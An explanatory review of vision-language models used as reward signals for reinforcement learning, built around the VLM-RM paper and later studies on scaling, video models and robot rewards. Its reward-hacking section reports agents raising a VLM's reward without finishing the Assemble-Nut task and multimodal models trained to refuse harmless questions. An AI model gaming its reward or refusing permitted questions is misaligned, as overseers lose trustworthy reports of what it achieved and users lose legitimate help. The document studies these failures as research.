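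EPIC distance can still be a useful indicator if the sample includes the situations that matter. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show what happens when it doesn't. Mirage matched the true reward in a maze everywhere except near one remote spot, where it was higher than at the goal. The distance between the two rewards was only 0.017 on a sample from an agent moving at random, which rarely reached that spot, but 0.397 on a sample that mixed random and expert behaviour. Agents trained on Mirage averaged a return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward.

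### Four CLIP models

Rocamonde and colleagues used both measures to study how the size of the CLIP model affects the reward. They tested four models on the kneeling task, listed here from smallest to largest: RN50, ViT-L-14, ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14.

The EPIC distance between CLIP's reward and the human labels fell roughly log-linearly with model size, so each doubling in size reduced it by a similar amount. All four distances were above 0.3, so even the largest model's correlation with the labels was below about 0.82.

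The trained agents' success rate jumped from 0% with the three smaller models to 100% with ViT-bigG-14. The judge's raw step counts also differ sharply between the two largest models, so the half-episode rule did not create the jump by counting many near misses as failures.

The two results fit together because EPIC distance averages over a whole set of pictures, while an RL agent looks for whatever scores highest. Suppose half the pictures in a set show kneeling, a quarter show squatting and a quarter show standing. Three imaginary models give standing a score of 0 and differ on the other two poses:

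| Imaginary model | Kneeling | Squatting | EPIC distance | Pose the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Squatting |
| Medium | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.47 | Squatting |
| Large | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.36 | Kneeling |

The scores change by the same amount at each step, and the distance falls almost evenly. But the medium model still scores squatting slightly higher than kneeling, so an agent that trains successfully will squat for the whole episode and fail every time. With the large model, kneeling scores highest and the agent kneels.

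Rocamonde and colleagues say that the distance falls predictably as model size increases, but that the exact point at which an agent can learn the task is difficult to predict. A user who measured a distance of 0.47 would know that the reward was better than one at 0.60, but not whether it was good enough to train on.

### How strong is the scaling evidence?

The team writes in the paper's introduction that it could learn the poses in the opening figure (kneeling, the lotus position, the splits and raised arms) only with the largest model. The scaling study covers only kneeling. Lindner and colleagues write in their blog post that they did not test the other poses because human evaluation is expensive, but that they would expect similar results. That is a reasonable guess, but the team tuned its training settings on kneeling. If it did so with the largest model, which the team does not specify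 in the paper, the settings may have suited that model better than the smaller ones.

Each model was used in only two training runs. If a model led to a successful agent in half of all runs, both runs would still fail a quarter of the time. The 0% result for ViT-H-14 is therefore weak evidence that the model can never be used to train an agent to kneel.

The models differ in design and training data as well as size. RN50 is one of OpenAI's original CLIP models and uses a convolutional network, an older design for processing images. The other three are vision transformers from OpenCLIP, an open-source project, and were trained on a different dataset, LAION-5B. Comparing RN50 with the others therefore can't separate the effects of size, design and data. But the jump in success came between ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14, which share a general design and a dataset. Size is a more plausible explanation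 there, though two models are not enough to establish a trend.

The labelled images are also limited because they all show the behaviour of an agent trained on the largest model, ViT-bigG-14. The team took the kneeling run in which that model gave the highest reward, collected episodes from all its checkpoints and had an author label the images. Using every checkpoint was sensible because the set then includes clumsy early behaviour as well as skilled kneeling, much like the mixed sample that exposed Mirage.

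This could bias the comparison in either direction. If ViT-L-14 gives a high score to an odd crouch that the largest model, ViT-bigG-14, scores low, an agent trained on ViT-L-14 would find that crouch, but it might barely appear among the labelled pictures, so the smaller model would look better than it is. But the team also chose a run in which high scores from ViT-bigG-14 went together with successful kneeling, which may favour the largest model. Pictures from agents trained on all four models would have made the test fairer.

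Rocamonde and colleagues say that EPIC distance to the human labels correlates well with how the trained agents perform. In the scaling study, the evidence for this comes from only four models, three of which failed completely and one of which succeeded completely.

The texture experiment gives some indirect evidence that model size matters. In the original scene, which CLIP interprets poorly, agents still knelt in 36% of episodes, presumably with the largest model. The three smaller models had a 0% success rate even with the better textures and camera.

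### Regularization on the humanoid

Goal-baseline regularization, the optional step that uses a neutral second prompt, lowered the EPIC distance for kneeling at every model size and helped the smaller models most. With the largest model, agents already succeeded every time without it, so it could not raise the success rate.

The team then tried regularization on the three failed poses, with strengths α of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The agents did about as well at 0.2 as without regularization, and worse at the higher values. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that regularization may be more useful for small CLIP models, or that it improves the reward too little to change what the agent learns. They report no comparison of agents trained with and without it on the smaller models, where it improved the distance most.

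The neutral prompt may also have been a problem. It was "a humanoid robot" for every pose, while the goal for crossed arms also mentioned standing up. The direction from the neutral prompt to the goal therefore combines standing with crossing the arms, and a robot that only stands may already score well along it. "A humanoid robot standing up" would have been a more precise baseline for all three failed poses. The team did not report trying it, and said that the cost of human evaluation made a more thorough study infeasible.

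## Later tests of vision-language reward models

In 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues expected larger models to give better rewards, and they blamed their failures on the limits of the CLIP models available at the time. They also called the method "remarkably robust" as long as the model was large enough. Other groups have since produced evidence on all three claims, though rarely with VLM-RM itself. Most used a different CLIP reward or a newer kind of VLM that can answer questions about pictures and videos.

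### Model size and training data

The scaling evidence in the VLM-RM paper came from one pose and four models. Two months later, *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, reported a similar scaling trend with another CLIP reward. The agents found, lifted and moved objects in a simulated house and opened apps on a simulated Android phone.

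Their reward is all or nothing. CLIP compares the current picture with the goal sentence and with sentences for other possible goals. A softmax then turns these similarities into shares that add up to 1:

p(goal) = exp(similarity to goal / τ) / sum of exp(similarity / τ) over all the sentences

The agent gets a reward of 1 if p is above a chosen threshold and 0 otherwise. A lower τ makes p more sensitive to small differences in similarity. If the goal sentence scores 0.30 and two others score 0.25 each, p is 0.58 with τ = 0.05 and 0.99 with τ = 0.01. Raising all the similarities equally leaves p unchanged, so the other sentences partly serve the same purpose as the neutral prompt in goal-baseline regularization.

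Increasing the VLM from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made the reward more accurate on recorded behaviour in the house environment. Agents trained on the larger models' rewards also did better on the true task. On the phone, a prompt describing the screen, such as "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android", worked better than an instruction to open the app, possibly because CLIP was trained on captions, which describe pictures.

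More recent work suggests that model size matters less than it seemed to in 2023. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 VLMs on 2,831 videos of real robots. None of the models in their main results is a CLIP model. Each model received a task description and a video and scored the outcome from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The team measured each model's error as the average number of points between its scores and scores that people had checked. The RoboReward models are versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-VL that the team trained to give these scores.

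| Model | Average error, all videos | Average error, RoboArena videos |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 1.032 | 0.929 |

Going from 4 to 8 billion parameters cut Qwen3-VL's error by 0.14, but training on robot videos cut it by 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger one. As a result, the trained 4B model beat the untrained 8B model. GPT-5 mini also beat GPT-5.

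The training helped only when the team added artificial failures to the data. Most public robot videos show successes, so the team made failures from them by pairing a video with an instruction the robot had not carried out, or by cutting the video off before the robot had finished. When the team trained the 4B model without these failures, its error rose to 1.450, much worse than with no extra training. A model trained mostly on successes presumably learns to give high scores to almost everything.

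The comparison somewhat favours the trained models, because the team made the training and test videos with the same procedure. The RoboArena videos are a harder test, since they show human-scored attempts by real robots, including natural failures. On these videos, training improved the 8B model by only 0.08, although the trained model still came first.

Lee and colleagues also used the scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks. They started from a policy that rarely succeeded and measured each result over 20 trials:

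| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

With 20 trials, the 5-percentage-point gain from Gemini on the monkey task is one extra success. The gap between the two models is much larger. In separate simulations, a reward model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of agents trained on it. The VLM-RM paper had used EPIC distance, rather than accuracy, to evaluate reward models.

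### From single poses to longer tasks

Rocamonde and colleagues expected more capable models to overcome most of the limitations they found. They suggested using video models for tasks that a single image cannot show. They also suggested models that could discuss a task with the user when it is too complex to describe easily in one prompt.

In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) included plain CLIP similarity, which they credited to the VLM-RM paper, in a direct comparison of rewards on seven simulated tasks. CLIP similarity solved only CartPole and failed at opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal, sweeping a cube into a hole, folding cloth, straightening a rope and carrying a glass of water. Several of these tasks depend on where objects are relative to each other, which CLIP had already failed to judge in experiments by Mahmoudieh and colleagues.

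In Wang and colleagues' own method, a newer VLM describes and compares two pictures from the agent's training, then chooses the one closer to the goal. A reward model learns from these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, as in the imitation library, except that the VLM replaces the human judge and each fragment is a single picture. The method beat CLIP on all seven tasks. On six, it matched or beat the same procedure with choices based on the true reward.

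The team also asked the VLM to score each picture from 0 to 1, but on every task this worked less well than asking it to compare two pictures. In the drawer task, the VLM probably gave 0 so often that the reward model learned to always predict 0. A comparison can still be useful when both pictures show failures, because one may be closer to success. But the VLM's comparisons became less accurate as the pictures became more alike, much as CLIP seems to have done poorly with crossed arms.

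CLIP may have done a little better than these results suggest. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) repeated the comparison using Wang and colleagues' code. CLIP scored higher than they had reported, and their own method scored lower on the ball task. But the general pattern held in *VLM-AR3L* (2026), where CLIP again did well on CartPole and struggled in more complex environments. So did MineCLIP, a version trained on Minecraft videos.

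The closest later test of VLM-RM is on a simulated humanoid. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MVR*, added its reward to each task's ordinary reward and compared the result with the ordinary reward alone. They also tested their own method, which scores videos from four camera angles with a video version of CLIP and reduces the VLM's influence as the behaviour improves. The table gives average returns out of 1,000 over three training runs:

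| Task | Task reward alone | With VLM-RM | With MVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 511 | 535 | 927 |
| Run | 648 | 15 | 749 |
| Climb stairs | 283 | 45 | 209 |
| Slide | 515 | 163 | 735 |
| Stand | 577 | 729 | 919 |
| Sit (simple) | 822 | 294 | 861 |
| Sit (hard) | 512 | 323 | 757 |
| Balance (simple) | 257 | 654 | 300 |
| Balance (hard) | 92 | 107 | 96 |

The running result is expected from a reward based on single images, because some frame of a running robot matches the word "running" best, and the agent gets the most reward by holding that pose. VLM-RM helped with standing and balancing, which fits a method designed for poses. But it made both sitting tasks worse, so the difficulty of rewarding movement can't fully explain the results.

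This was a demanding test for VLM-RM. Luo and colleagues used ViT-H-14, which had a 0% success rate on kneeling in the original study. To save compute, they rendered only one episode in nine and trained a second model to estimate the reward for the rest. The results are therefore better evidence about this lower-compute version than about the original set-up with the largest CLIP model.

Video doesn't solve the problem if the model ignores the order of events. Lindner, who led the VLM-RM project, helped test this in *ViSTa Dataset* (Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues, 2024). The dataset contains over 4,000 videos of tasks with one to eight steps, set in a virtual home, Minecraft and the real world. A model has to match each video with the right description. In one problem, both descriptions include putting a fork in a sink, turning on the water and taking the fork out, but in different orders.

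CLIP can only guess at problems that depend on the order of steps. It accepts only still images, so the team averaged its embeddings of 32 frames, and the average is the same whatever order the frames are in. ViCLIP, a small video model, was also barely better than always guessing the most common answer. GPT-4o did better, but its score on these problems began to fall after four steps and was down by about half at eight. All three models recognised objects well, which was often enough to match longer videos with their descriptions when order didn't matter. A test without reordered steps would therefore have overstated the models' abilities.

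By 2026, several groups were training VLMs to follow a robot's progress through a video. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B version of Qwen3-VL on over a million recordings from 21 types of robot. The model learns to estimate progress frame by frame from successful recordings. It also learns to pick the better of two recordings, which lets it learn from failed attempts that nobody has scored. Some of the training videos run partly backwards to teach the model to recognise when a robot undoes its own work.

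The team tested Robometer on robots in six new scenes. One measure was Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of attempts at a task that the model ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. Robometer scored 0.64, compared with 0.50 for RoboReward 4B and 0.47 for RoboReward 8B. Without ties, a score of 0.64 means the model ranks 82% of pairs correctly, and 0.50 means 75%. Robometer still scored 0.55 when the team trained it on RoboReward's data, so the training method accounts for part of the gain and the extra data for the rest.

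Not every specialised model improves so clearly. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained the 8B version of Qwen3-VL to rate the progress shown in a video frame on an 11-point scale. Its average error fell from 37.8% to 30.2% of the full scale, but the share of frames it rated exactly right rose only from 13.1% to 13.9%. The labels were also rough, because they were based on how much of the video had passed rather than what the robot had achieved.

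These results support the prediction that models which process video can supervise more kinds of task. They are less encouraging about doing so zero-shot, because the best robot reward models needed a lot of robot data. The suggestion about dialogue is still largely untested in this work. Many of the newer VLMs can hold a conversation, but the researchers used them to judge behaviour, not to ask users what they wanted.

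### Reward hacking

In their blog post, Lindner and colleagues wrote that they were somewhat surprised to find little evidence of reward hacking. In preliminary experiments with smaller CLIP models, they had seen behaviour that looked like reward hacking, but it went away entirely with bigger models. They called robustness to optimization pressure the first major open question. They wanted to know whether the reward would still be right after an agent had spent millions of steps looking for ways to raise it, and how this depends on the size of the supervising model and the strength of the training.

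Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking either. Their agents' CLIP reward consistently differed from the true reward, but the two rose together throughout training. This is encouraging, though longer training or a stronger agent could still have made them diverge.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear failure with a newer model. In the simulated task Assemble-Nut, a robot arm has to pick up a nut and fit it over a peg. The team trained an agent with rewards only from Qwen3-VL 8B, which judged from video whether the robot had succeeded. Over five training runs, the VLM's reward rose, but the agent never completed the task.

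The VLM often classified attempts as successful too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut. It also missed some real successes. Suppose it accepts 80% of videos that end with the nut in the gripper and 60% of those that end with the nut on the peg. An agent that stops after picking up the nut then gets an average reward of 0.8 per episode, while one that puts it on the peg gets 0.6. Even if the VLM accepted both equally often, the agent would get no extra reward for learning the harder step of putting the nut on the peg.

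Gumbsch and colleagues' remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the VLM unchanged and rewrites its instructions before training starts. The team cuts a few successful demonstrations into clips that end at different points and labels each clip as finished or unfinished. A second VLM looks at the mistakes and proposes a new instruction, which the program keeps if it improves this score:

score = share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

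Because the weight is small, avoiding false successes matters far more than recognising real ones. In a can-moving task, the model given the original instruction accepted every finished clip but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones, for a score of 0.739 + 0.01 = 0.749. With the best new instruction, it rejected every unfinished clip and accepted 68.8% of the finished ones, for a score of 1 + 0.00688, or about 1.007. An instruction that made the model always answer "no" would score almost as much, 1.000, but the agent would learn nothing from it. The search sometimes gets stuck on such an instruction, so the team runs it several times and keeps the best result.

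The new instructions describe what success looks like in more detail. Some still work even though they are wrong about the scene, such as one that calls a blue stick red. With the new instructions, success rates rose by up to 40% in one set of simulated tasks. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, agents did about as well as with a hand-written test for success.

The method is less convenient than VLM-RM because someone has to provide and label demonstrations. The labelled clips also come only from successful attempts. The VLM can learn from them not to reward a half-finished task, but they contain few of the strange behaviours an agent might discover during training. The team measured the perfect rejection rate for the can task on the same clips it used to choose the instruction, so the rate may not hold for new behaviour.

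Larger and newer models have the same problem. *SOLE-R1* (2026) compared the success that a reward model reported with what the robot had done. General-purpose VLMs such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly through reward hacking, with high reported success and low true success. SOLE-R1, a model built to reward robots, more often failed because its rewards were too flat or noisy to learn from. This failure is safer because the user can see that the robot hasn't learned the task. All the models sometimes missed brief events or gave credit when objects were merely close together or lined up.

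Another remedy is to let the VLM give hints but not decide what counts as success. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, use VLM comparisons to learn a function Φ that estimates how close each state s is to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole episode, the intermediate terms cancel. If Φ is 0 at the end, the discounted extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent can't change that total, so it gains nothing in the long run by collecting hints, even if they are wrong. EPIC distance ignores the same kind of bonus. But the agent still needs a true reward for completing the task, and VLM-RM was meant for tasks that don't have one.

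Making the trained model larger is not a complete solution either. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, used RL to train multimodal language models, not robots, on questions about images. Some questions were harmless and some were risky, and the model had to decide whether to answer. The team varied the size of the model in training, which corresponds to the agent in VLM-RM and not to CLIP. One of its automatic rewards looked only at the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. The models learned to refuse harmless questions. A much larger VLM judged how many responses were reward hacking:

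| Size of trained model | Responses judged to be reward hacking |
|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% |
| 4B | 33.2% |
| 8B | 19.1% |
| 32B | 18.3% |

The hacking rate fell with model size but hardly changed between 8B and 32B. At 32B, RL still made the response worse in 54.9% of comparisons with the model's earlier version. A reward that also checked the content against reference answers reduced the hacking rate at 32B to 11.9% and the share of worse responses to 26.4%. Improving the reward therefore helped more than increasing the model's size from 8B to 32B. The study can't answer Lindner and colleagues' question about larger supervisors, because its rewards came from fixed rules.

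### The authors' position on alignment

Rocamonde and his co-authors presented VLM-RM as a toy model and did not consider it enough on its own to align powerful AI systems. Lindner and colleagues compared it with Constitutional AI, in which one language model supervises another according to a short list of written principles. They added that if the method produced agents that pursued the wrong goal, researchers could study those agents as "model organisms", simple examples on which to test better safeguards.

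In the paper, Rocamonde and colleagues name two ways the reward can be wrong. The prompt may leave out something the user cares about. For instance, a prompt that asks a robot to clear a table omits the requirement not to break the plates. The VLM may also misinterpret the prompt in a new situation. The researchers expected better models to reduce the second problem, but thought the overall risk would grow as tasks became harder to describe in one prompt.

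They therefore called it crucial, in practical use, to monitor the trained agents independently of the automated feedback. In the Assemble-Nut runs, for example, someone watching only the VLM's reward would have seen steady improvement, but the simulator's own record of success showed that the robot had never finished the task.
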